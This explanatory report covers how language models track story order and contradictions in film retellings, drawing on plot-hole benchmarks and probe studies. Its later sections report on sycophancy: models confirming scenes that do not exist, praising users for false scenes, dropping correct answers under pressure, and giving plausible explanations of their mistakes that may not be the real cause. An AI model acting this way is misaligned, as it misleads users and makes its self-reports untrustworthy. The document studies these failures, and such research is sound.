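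### When the order of telling is a good guide

Writers usually tell events in the order they happen. If a story says "Ben sold the desk. Carla found the letter," readers would assume that the sale came first. A model that has learned this pattern will assume the same, so it may seem unfair to call that assumption a failure of reasoning.

In the texts studied, earlier events are usually mentioned first, though in some the margin is modest. In MATRES, the event mentioned first happened first in 50% of pairs and second in 32%, and most of the other pairs had no clear order. Assuming that events happened in the order they are mentioned would therefore be right for about 61% of the pairs with a clear order, and for 76% in the stories by Sakhawat and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues searched The Pile for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and found that when cause and effect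 appeared close together, the cause was mentioned first about 61% of the time.

A tendency this strong is a reasonable default when a text gives no other information about order, but it is a poor reason to contradict the text. The stories in the experiment by Yamin and colleagues stated each cause explicitly, so the models did not need a default, and the objection does little to excuse their errors there. It applies better to passages such as the one about Ben selling the desk, where the only clues to the order are the words "months earlier" and "had hidden" two sentences before.

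The shortcut is also least reliable at important points in the plot. A film may open with a confession to make viewers wonder what led to it, and a detective story usually saves the earliest events for the end. In the version that starts with Ana's confession, the order of telling matches the order of events for 10 of the 15 pairs (67%), close to the usual rate. But a retelling that followed it would get the first and last events wrong, and might give Ben a reason for selling the desk that he could not have had.

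## Keeping a story free of contradictions

A plot hole is an event or statement that contradicts what the story has already established. A retelling contains one if Ben sells the desk to get rid of the letter before he learns that the letter exists. To avoid plot holes, a model has to track where people and things are, who is alive, who knows what, and when each of these facts changed.

### What each event changes

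For the plot about the letter, the facts to track are:

| After this event | Where the letter is | Who has the desk | Who knows about the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ana hides the letter | In the desk | Ana and Ben | Ana |
| C: Ben sells the desk | In the desk | Carla | Ana |
| D: Carla finds the letter | With Carla | Carla | Ana, Carla |
| E: Carla blackmails Ana | With Carla | Carla | Ana, Carla |
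| F: Ana confesses to Ben | With Carla | Carla | Ana, Carla, Ben |

Carla can't quote the letter before she finds it. If a retelling has her quote a line from it while she haggles with Ben over the price of the desk, even a reader who hasn't seen the film can tell that something is wrong.

Each fact also needs a time in story order. If the film opens with Ana's confession and then flashes back, Ben knows about the letter in the first scene but not in the scenes that follow. This is consistent because those scenes take place earlier. A model that recorded that Ben knows, but not when he found out, might have him act on that knowledge in the flashback.

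Ben's promotion isn't in the table because it changes none of these facts, so a model can't tell when the promotion happened by checking for contradictions.

### How FlawedFictions inserts plot holes

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models detect plot holes in short stories. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, focuses on continuity errors. A statement is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false.

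"Everything else" includes what readers know about the world. The researchers give the example of *Citizen Kane*, in which Kane dies alone and reporters then investigate his last words. Viewers know without being told that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone.

The researchers inserted errors into existing stories by people, mainly with the help of GPT-4o:

1. A model divided the story into three acts and listed facts that the first act established about the characters and setting.
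2. It rated how much each fact mattered to the later acts. The researchers kept facts of moderate importance, since changing a trivial one might alter nothing and changing a central one might turn the story into nonsense.
3. A model rewrote the story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model examined the changed lines five times. The story stayed in the set only if the model found a contradiction at least four times.
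6. At least three people judged whether the error was real, and the researchers went by the majority.

In one original story, the narrator eats at a house where some girls live, and he doesn't see them again after they go out. The altered version keeps the statement that he doesn't see them again, but the girls are standing close by when two men later carry in a corpse. Another story begins on a late October afternoon and then describes morning mist and blooming branches.

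About 70% of the edited stories passed the human check, which left 207 with plot holes. The researchers added 207 unaltered stories. The stories averaged 731 words.

### How well models and people found the holes

In the detection task, a model had to determine whether a story contained a continuity error. In the localization task, it also had to identify the sentences with the error and the sentences they contradicted, and it got credit for finding at least one of each. A program that always answered "no error" would score about 50% on both tasks, because that was the correct answer for unaltered stories.

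The researchers also made a harder set of 200 fairy tales that averaged about 2,700 words:

| Model | Short stories: detection | Short stories: localization | Longer stories: detection | Longer stories: localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
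| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| People | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

The people were nine undergraduates studying English, who gave three responses for each of 50 short stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well overall but made different mistakes. It found 83% of the plot holes, and 73% of the stories it flagged had one. The students found 64%, but 84% of the stories they flagged had one. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the students' errors mostly to overlooked details.

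Models more often misread the story. They treated a bluff as an inconsistency, or lost count of the surviving characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it a contradiction when a character said he would not try any suit more than once and then tried several suits.

Performance fell sharply on the longer stories, where even o1 barely beat a program that always answered "no error". Length may not be the only reason, because the longer stories were all fairy tales. But longer stories also tended to be harder within the short set. That correlation was weak, at about −0.1 to −0.2, but statistically significant for 13 of the 14 models tested.

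More thinking time often didn't help. When o1's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its detection score fell from 71% to 69%. The same change raised o3-mini's detection score from 55% to 63% but lowered its localization score from 52% to 47%. High effort seems to have made o3-mini more likely to report errors. Among the longer stories, it flagged most of those with plot holes, but more than half of the stories it flagged had none. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose localization score rose from 55% to 66% with thinking.

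The researchers noticed that reasoning models often identified the wrong contradiction and kept building on it. Checking every pair of sentences for conflicts also takes a lot of computation. A story with 40 sentences has 780 pairs, and one with 160 has 12,720.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a later result is much higher. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of FlawedFictions by rewarding correct answers. Its detection score on the remaining stories rose from 57% to 89%, and its reasoning shrank from about 400 tokens to 115.

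This is weaker evidence of better reading than it seems. The test used only about 62 stories and did not require the model to locate the error. In FlawedFictions, every story with a plot hole also contains passages that a model rewrote, while the unaltered stories were written entirely by people. Training could therefore have taught Qwen to recognize rewritten prose. Ahuja and colleagues doubted that the models they tested used such clues, partly because those models flagged so many unaltered stories. That argument doesn't apply to a model trained on the benchmark.

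### Plot holes in summaries and adaptations

Ahuja and colleagues then looked for plot holes in stories that models had written. They had several models summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retell the benchmark's 207 original stories in a modern setting. They report that detected plot holes rose by more than 50% in the summaries and more than 100% in the adaptations, compared with the originals.

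Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the errors and checked each one it reported. It flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. For the adaptations, the rate rose from 14% in the originals to 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% for GPT-4o-mini. The relative increases for the best models are therefore 45% for summaries and 93% for adaptations, slightly below the headline figures.

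Many of these detections must be false alarms. The benchmark results imply that this detector wrongly flagged about 15% of the short unaltered stories and 31% of the longer ones, almost the same as its rates for the originals here. False alarms were more common on longer texts, and the summaries were shorter than the fairy tales, so the difference in length would make the increase in the summaries look smaller than it is. But a summary has to skip steps, and a detector could mistake a harmless gap for a contradiction.

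Some omissions cause contradictions. In one fairy tale, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon was supposed to be asleep when he chased the prince. Likewise, if a retelling of the plot about the letter left out the discovery, Carla would blackmail Ana with a letter she had never found.

### What probes find and what models answer

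A model can have information about a contradiction without reporting it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) compared the information models have with what they report, using 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human reading. In one story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and then orders a cheeseburger. The coherent version is almost identical, but Mary has never worried about her diet.

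As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict one property of the text from these numbers, in this case whether the story was coherent. If a probe works on stories that were not in its training set, the numbers must contain information related to coherence, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information.

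The researchers used probes at the end of the sentence with the contradiction and at the end of the story. They also asked the models themselves about the story's coherence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
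| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 74% |

At the contradiction, the probes separated the coherent and incoherent versions far better than the models' answers did. When asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61.

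This comparison favors the probes, because the researchers pointed them to the relevant sentence while the models had to judge a whole story. The gap is smaller at the end of the story, where two of the models answered more accurately than their probes. Weaker probe results there don't prove that the models had lost the information, because a model can use attention to go back to earlier tokens, as the Llama models did when they judged the order of two passages.

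The probes may also have detected surprise rather than contradiction. In a third version of each story, a new passage explained the conflict away. Mary's friend Joan, for instance, had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is still unexpected, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes trained to separate these stories from the incoherent ones were right only 41% to 64% of the time. A model that can't tell surprise from contradiction might "correct" a twist when it retells a film.

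The probes were generally better at detecting events that clashed with the setting, such as rain in a desert, than behavior that clashed with a character's traits. De Langis and colleagues suggest that general knowledge helps with the setting, while the fact that Mary is a vegetarian comes only from the story. The same is true of who knows about Ana's letter.

Reasoning didn't remove the problem. Qwen3 8B sometimes reported faults that weren't there. It flagged one story because a man who went for walks also worked out before and after them. The study covers only 25 pairs of stories and six open models, none among the strongest now available.

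### Errors in long stories that models write

The stories in these tests were short. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions in much longer ones. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The benchmark sorts errors into 19 types in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules and geography of the story's world, factual details, and style.

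The timeline and plot category covers contradictory dates and durations, people or objects in two places at once, effects without causes, causes that violate the story's logic, and abandoned plot elements. If Carla quoted the letter too early, the error would fall under the characters category, which includes people knowing things they couldn't have learned.

OpenAI's o4-mini searched the stories for errors and quoted the conflicting passages. The rates for some well-known models were:

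| Model | Average length (words) | All errors per 10,000 words | Timeline and plot errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.128 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.670 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.440 |

GPT-5's rate, taken literally, would mean one timeline or plot error in more than 400,000 words, the length of several novels. The true rate is probably higher, because the checker misses many errors. When the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 other stories, it found 55% of them, including 60% of the timeline errors. Two professional writers found less than a fifth. Errors that nobody planted may be even harder to notice.

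The choice of judge matters even more. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on 100 of the same prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. For stories of about 10,000 words written in one go, the paper reported 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's rate is about 70 times GPT-5's in the earlier test, and it would be surprising if OpenAI's newer model were so much worse.

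Part of the difference comes from how the tests count errors. According to Wan and Chen, the released code for ConStory-Bench counts how many types of error a story contains, so five contradictory dates count as one error. But counting Luna's errors this way still gives 5.4 per 10,000 words. The two tests therefore don't establish how often models contradict themselves, although scores from the same judge can still show which models do better.

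Li and colleagues found that the number of errors rose roughly in line with the length of the story. The conflicting statements were often far apart. When dates contradicted each other, the original date appeared on average 23% of the way through the story and the conflicting one 49% of the way through. But switches in the narrator's point of view usually contradicted something close by.

The models also tended to be less certain where they made errors. The researchers measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. In two Qwen3 models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text. This fits the idea that a model with no firm record of a fact picks one of several plausible continuations, but entropy also rises wherever a story could go in many directions.

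Wan and Chen tested whether keeping an explicit record reduces contradictions. After each chapter, their program has the model update a list of past events, unresolved questions, and each character's location, knowledge and possessions. For stories of about 100,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna made 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with this program and 9.4 when it relied on a summary that it rewrote after every chapter.

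To compare stories of different lengths fairly, the judge counted only contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence. Judges miss more errors when they have to list every contradiction in a very long story.

The program could also search earlier chapters, so the list doesn't account for the whole improvement. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, removing only the list raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4, and timeline and plot errors were among those that increased most visibly. The model searched earlier chapters much more often, but this didn't make up for the missing list.

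A story that a model invents only has to be consistent with itself, while a retelling also has to match the film.

### How many changes a model can compute at once

In theory, language models might lose track of changing facts because they can perform only a fixed number of steps that depend on one another before producing each token. Most of today's models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next.

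Suppose Ana's letter is in one of five identical envelopes, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. Where the letter ends up depends on the order of the swaps as well as which swaps took place. A model could apply one swap per layer, but with enough swaps it would run out of layers.

A model can use fewer layers by combining neighboring swaps. One layer could work out the joint effect of each pair, and each later layer could combine the previous layer's results in the same way. In an idealized version, ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 swaps, because 2^10 = 1,024. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) therefore describes the depth required for many such problems as growing with the logarithm of the input's length. Longer inputs still require more depth, but a trained model has a fixed number of layers.

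Theorists describe the limit using two classes of problems. The first, TC0, contains those that a highly parallel computation can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains that transformers can't solve problems outside TC0 in a single pass. Tracking state in general, including the swapped envelopes, belongs to the second class, NC1. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that the argument that transformers can't do this for arbitrarily long inputs assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. Most theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it.

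Writing down intermediate steps loosens the limit. If the model writes down the letter's position after each swap, it only has to read that position and apply the next swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as sending information from the deep layers back to the shallow ones.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that written steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They add much more for problems that have to be solved in sequence if their number grows in proportion to the input, as it would with one line per swap.

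### Whether ordinary plots come near the limit

Ordinary plots probably don't come near this limit, although no study appears to have measured this. Most changes in a story replace an old fact with a new one. Once the text states that Carla has the letter, a model doesn't need to work out everywhere the letter has been. Many facts also change independently. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that a model following two people's locations can update each one separately, without one long chain of calculations.

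Some facts depend on others. When Ben sells the desk, the letter goes with it, even if the text mentions only the desk. But this takes only one extra inference, and large models have dozens of layers. A film in which thieves keep swapping identical briefcases would be closer to the envelope problem, as would a time-travel story in which the past keeps changing. Even in such films, viewers can probably follow only a few swaps.

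The limit on successive steps is therefore a poor explanation for most of the errors in these experiments. Mary's story requires a model to connect one fact with one later event, and the short stories in FlawedFictions average only 731 words. If the limit were the main problem, longer reasoning should have helped o1 and o3-mini more than it did. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 papers which found that written reasoning mainly helps with mathematics and symbolic problems, and helps little with common sense.

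A model may also be able to compute something in principle without having learned from training to do it reliably. It has enough layers to work out that Carla can't quote a letter she hasn't found. But it still has to take into account what she knows at that point in the story while it is writing her conversation with Ben about the price of the desk.

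## How models respond when told they are wrong

A user who notices a mistake in a retelling will often point it out. Suppose a model has written that Ben got his promotion after he sold the desk, and the user replies that the promotion came first. The model can respond in four ways:

- A justified revision changes the answer because of good evidence, such as a page of the screenplay in which Ben celebrates his promotion at the desk.
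- Unjustified agreement changes the answer only because the user objected.
- Unjustified resistance keeps the answer despite good evidence against it.
- An admission of ignorance tells the user that the model doesn't know when the promotion happens.

A model can also be right to keep its answer if it has good grounds and the user offers none. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a revision should be judged by the evidence the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. Even a credible source can be wrong, and a user may happen to be right without offering any support.

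They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, as an ideal for comparison. Suppose there are only two possible orders, the model is right with probability p, and the user is right with probability u. If the two disagree and make their mistakes independently, the chance that the model is right becomes:

p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)u]

If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being correct, and a user who is right 90% of the time says it is wrong, that chance falls to 14%, so the model should change its answer. If the model starts at 95% and the user is right 70% of the time, the chance falls only to 89%. However, a model rarely has information about how reliable a user is, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim that models reason this way.

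### Margaret Atwood and *Father Brown*

Atwood's conversation with Claude in March 2026 included most of these responses. Claude first named Uncle Mirth as the murderer. It said he wanted revenge on the people he had trapped in a mill and had sabotaged an elevator, knowing that the selfish Sir Mortimer would push his way in first. Atwood replied that the episode only makes Uncle Mirth look guilty. Claude withdrew its answer, said it hadn't found the real murderer in its searches, and asked her who it was.

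Atwood named Henry Kirov, Uncle Mirth's nephew. Claude accepted this without searching again and wrote that the nephew had presumably framed his uncle, a classic misdirection in the style of Agatha Christie. When Atwood added that the motives were inheritance and revenge, Claude said these made perfect sense.

Later she mentioned that she had found her information online, and Claude ran another search. This time it named Jacob Doyle, a nephew of Sir Mortimer, Henry and Uncle Mirth. This made Henry one of the uncles, which contradicted the answer Claude had accepted earlier, but Claude didn't point that out.

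Claude gave plausible reasons for a false answer, and then for a correction that its own search contradicted. Its reasons for the correction would have fit almost any relative Atwood might have named, so they were not evidence against any particular suspect. They also may not have been what led Claude to its answer.

Even the last version may contain a mistake. PBS SoCal's synopsis of *The Crackpot of the Empire* supports Atwood's first correction, since it mentions that someone may be manipulating Uncle Mirth. But it calls the two murdered brothers George and Mortimer and doesn't name the killer.

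Claude reasonably trusted Atwood, since it had no good information of its own, she had seen the episode, and her first correction was right. Its mistake was treating her answer as settled. Claude did better when she wrote that she thought the killer's assumed name was Jacob, because it noticed her uncertainty and suggested that she check. When she asked whether he was posing as Uncle Mirth's biographer, it explained why that would be a good disguise but said it couldn't confirm the detail and was taking her word for it. She then said she knew this from the opening scene. Users often have evidence they don't mention, which makes it harder for a model to judge how reliable a correction is.

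This was only one conversation, with the free version of Claude, and Atwood asked who the murderer was and why he did it, not what order the events happened in.

### Scenes that don't exist

A larger study tested whether models would agree that a film contains a scene that isn't in it. Ashique KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who led the research, says in The Conway Daily Sun that it began when he asked ChatGPT about its favorite scene in *Good Will Hunting* and then asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one vividly.

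Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, repeated this with 1,000 of the highest-rated films on IMDb. If a model didn't confirm the scene when first asked, they sent a second message insisting that the user meant a scene with an explicit reference to Hitler. On average, the 12 models confirmed that such a scene existed in 41% of films after the first message and in 53% after the second.

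Some of these answers were correct. The researchers searched the films' screenplays and subtitles and found that about 12% do mention Hitler. The paper also reports how many of the real references each model confirmed and how many of its confirmations were correct. From these two figures it is possible to work out roughly how often each model confirmed a reference that didn't exist:

| Model | Confirmed a reference in films that have one | Confirmed a reference in films that have none |
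|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 77% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96% | 75% |

Claude Opus 4 rarely invented a scene, but it also failed to confirm most of the real references. GPT-5 confirmed nearly all the real references, along with about two-thirds of the imaginary ones. The models differed much more in how readily they agreed than in how well they told real references from imaginary ones, though Grok 4 was somewhat better than the others at telling them apart. The first column also overstates how well the models did, because a model got credit for confirming a real reference even if it made up what the scene contained.

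The study's main test covered the same films and 1,000 popular novels, and had three stages:

1. Each of the five models in the table wrote two true statements and two false ones about every film and novel.
2. The models judged these statements without seeing the original labels. They could answer that they didn't know.
3. In a new conversation, a user told each model about two favorite scenes, which were really the two false statements that the model had written.

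When the models judged their own statements about films, 92% to 99% of their answers matched their original labels. In the third stage, however, DeepSeek agreed that the false scenes were in the films 64.6% of the time, Gemini 58.7%, GPT-5 13.3% and Grok 11.2%. Claude agreed in very few cases. The results for novels were similar.

Gemini praised a user for choosing a scene that isn't in *3 Idiots*, in which the hero accepts a scholarship to study abroad. Claude, by contrast, rejected the claim that the father in *Children of Heaven* locks his children in their room, and pointed out that he never learns their secret.

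GPT-5 did far better here than with the references to Hitler, probably because many of the false statements contradicted the main plot. In one, for example, the police recapture the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* after his escape. A passing mention of Hitler doesn't contradict anything in the story, so a model can't use the plot to rule it out. A mistaken claim about when Ben got his promotion is more like the mention of Hitler than the false claim about the hero's recapture.

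The researchers had no independent list of correct answers for the main test. If a model wrongly labeled a real scene as false and later agreed that it was in the film, the user had corrected a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these cases from sycophancy. They tested only whether scenes were in the film, not when they occurred.

### Why models agree too readily

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user because the user said so, whatever the evidence. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues proposed an influential explanation based on how developers train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict what people would choose. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the preference model.

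Shapira and colleagues summarize research in which both people and preference models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for agreeing, even when the user is mistaken.

Later models still change their answers when challenged, though less often in some tests than in others. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", a question that contains no information about the subject, and 15% to 34% when the user made a false claim. OpenAI's o3 abandoned a correct answer in 18% of trials.

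Models seem to accept a user's claims more easily when they know less. Kelley's *Study*, a University of Arizona news article, describes a test of seven older models, all of which were more susceptible to misinformation about obscure topics. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) looked at answers that were uncertain before the user stated a false belief. With reasoning turned on, Qwen adopted the false belief in 56.1% of these cases and Doubao in 39.8%, both higher rates than without reasoning. Claude was in a similar position when Atwood named Henry Kirov, because it had no answer of its own.

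The wording of a correction also affects how models respond. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, especially if the statement was in the first person. A user who isn't sure when Ben got his promotion might therefore get a more reliable answer by asking than by stating a guess.

Shapira and colleagues doubt that approval-seeking explains all of this. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to four models from 2026 and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. The models often adopted the wrong answer whoever made the claim. They followed a user more often than a neutral third party, but far less often than an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

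The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, so the models weren't just tailoring their answers to please a user who would see them. The researchers conclude that factual sycophancy is an excessive form of the useful tendency to revise an answer when new information enters the context.

This result doesn't refute the explanation based on training. Rewards for agreement could have taught the models a general habit of accepting what they read, which would persist even with no user to please. But the result does suggest that a search can mislead a model just as a user can. If a search returns a review that wrongly places Ben's promotion after the sale, the model may accept the error even more readily than if it came from a user.

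### True and false corrections

A count of changed answers doesn't show whether a model is open to correction or sycophantic. Two models could each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, then change 50 answers when challenged. If the first abandons 40 correct answers and fixes 10 wrong ones, it ends up with 20 correct. If the second abandons 10 and fixes 40, it ends up with 80.

In the study that Kelley describes, DeepSeek-R1 was one of four models that corrected their errors every time they got a second chance, but it was also the easiest to persuade. The researchers attributed this mostly to sarcastic answers that they couldn't interpret reliably, so the comparison is imperfect. Some models also accepted a false statement and then rejected it in the same conversation.

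Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two tendencies separately:

yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under pressure / all answers that were correct at first

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all answers that were wrong at first

To apply pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. To supply evidence, the researchers gave the model a reference note on the subject. They also tried the same note worded as the user's own opinion. The averages over four sets of questions were:

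| Model | Yielding under pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown evidence. Qwen3 gave in to pressure much less often and was only somewhat less willing to update. All four models gave the same information less weight when it was presented as the user's opinion. This precaution is generally sensible, but it means that someone who accurately describes a scene from memory may have more trouble correcting a model than someone who pastes in a source.

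These models are small, and the test leaves out two important cases: rejecting a reference note that is wrong, and deciding whether to accept a true correction that comes without evidence. Users who correct a model about a film are probably right but offer no evidence most of the time.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, and found that this could also make them ignore evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training lowered Llama 3.1's yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered its updating rate on reference notes by 53.7 points. Training it to accept evidence raised its updating rate on a set of mathematics questions by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding rate by 11.7. This trade-off did not always occur. On questions about little-known subjects, training the model against pressure lowered its yielding rate by 41.9 points and raised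 its updating rate by 9.6.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in stronger models. Half of their suggestions in this part of the study were false answers to questions the model had got right, and the other half were correct answers to questions it had got wrong:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
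| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it was also reluctant to believe credible sources. It accepted an average of 27% of their suggestions, and because half of the suggestions were true and half were false, it accepted at most 54% of the true ones. Sonnet 5 was too willing to believe them. It accepted 98% of their suggestions, including at least 96% of the false ones.

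Whether Sonnet 5 was wrong to do so is debatable. A reader with no better information should normally believe a textbook, and these sources looked reliable. But Sonnet 5 also abandoned answers it had already gotten right.

Instructions that warned models against deferring to users lowered both rates. Shapira and colleagues looked for the reason inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions in each model, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, including true ones. When they searched separately for the weights involved in updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

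*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a more specific signal, a direction in a model's internal numbers that marks when it gives way to a user. In eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a usable signal appeared only above a certain size. Developers might be able to monitor or remove such a signal, but the results from removing weights suggest that they would also have to check whether the model could still accept valid corrections.

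### Self-correction without new evidence

Sometimes a user asks a model to check its answer without supplying any evidence. Researchers call the model's attempt to correct itself in this situation intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying.

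A second attempt can lower accuracy because it puts correct answers at risk as well as wrong ones:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × share of those fixed) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

If a model is right 80% of the time, fixing 30% of its errors adds 6 percentage points to its accuracy. But if it also changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones, that removes 8 points, for a net loss of 2. A more accurate model has to be more selective about changing its answers, because it has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose.

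*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains why tests of a model's ability to find its own mistakes must exclude outside help. Improving after a search, or after being told it was wrong, doesn't show that the model could have found the mistake alone. Atwood's first correction gave Claude this kind of help because it ruled out Uncle Mirth.

Reasoning models have made the 2023 result partly out of date, since they often correct themselves before they give an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models would correct errors that researchers had planted in their output. Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy without thinking time and 89.4% with it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised its accuracy without thinking time to 79.3%. The model could evidently correct many of these errors but rarely did so unless something prompted it.

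Ordinary models have some ability to correct themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors partway through models' reasoning and found some self-correction in every model tested, though DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recovered best. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that further rounds of checking brought only marginal gains for models that already reason at length.

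Much of this evidence comes from mathematics and similar problems, where a model can redo a calculation and compare the results. A model could similarly find a plot hole by rereading a retelling, but the reasoning models that Ahuja and colleagues tested were unreliable at this.

When neither the weights nor the context shows where Ben's promotion belongs in the story, a model asked "Are you sure?" can only repeat its guess, make a different one or admit that it doesn't know. Claude couldn't have got from Uncle Mirth to Jacob Doyle by reasoning either, and it found the name Doyle only when it searched again.

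## Whether the reason a model gives for its mistake is the real one

Suppose a user asks a model to list, in story order, the events of the film about the letter, and the model puts Ana's confession first. The user points out that the confession comes last and asks why the model started with it. The model replies, "I was following the film's flashback structure."

In this reply, the model claims that the film opens with the confession and then flashes back, and that this structure led it to put the confession first. Anyone can check the first claim by watching the film, but that won't show whether the second is true.

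A reply can be wrong about the film but right about the source of the error, or the reverse. The film may open with the confession, but the model may have copied the order of events in the user's question. Or the film may be linear, and the model may have followed a review that wrongly described flashbacks, which would make the reply wrong about the film but roughly right about the source of the error.

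The reply about flashbacks is plausible in all of these cases because it sounds reasonable, but it is faithful only if it names the factors that produced the answer.

### Testing the explanation

Several things could have put the confession first. To test each one, someone could change it and ask for the retelling again:

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| The order of scenes in an attached screenplay | Rearrange the scenes into story order |
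| The order of events in the user's question | Mention the confession last |
| A review that opens with the confession | Remove the review or reorder its sentences |
| A general tendency to start such stories with a confession | Supply the events in random order, with new names and no title |
| Chance in the choice of tokens | Nothing, but repeat the request many times |

Suppose the model wrongly puts the confession first in 80 of 100 runs with the original screenplay, and in 30 of 100 with the scenes rearranged into chronological order. The flashbacks would then account for about 50 of the 80 errors, assuming they never prevent one, but there would be no way to tell which 50. If the model gave the flashbacks as the reason all 80 times, it would be wrong about 30 times.

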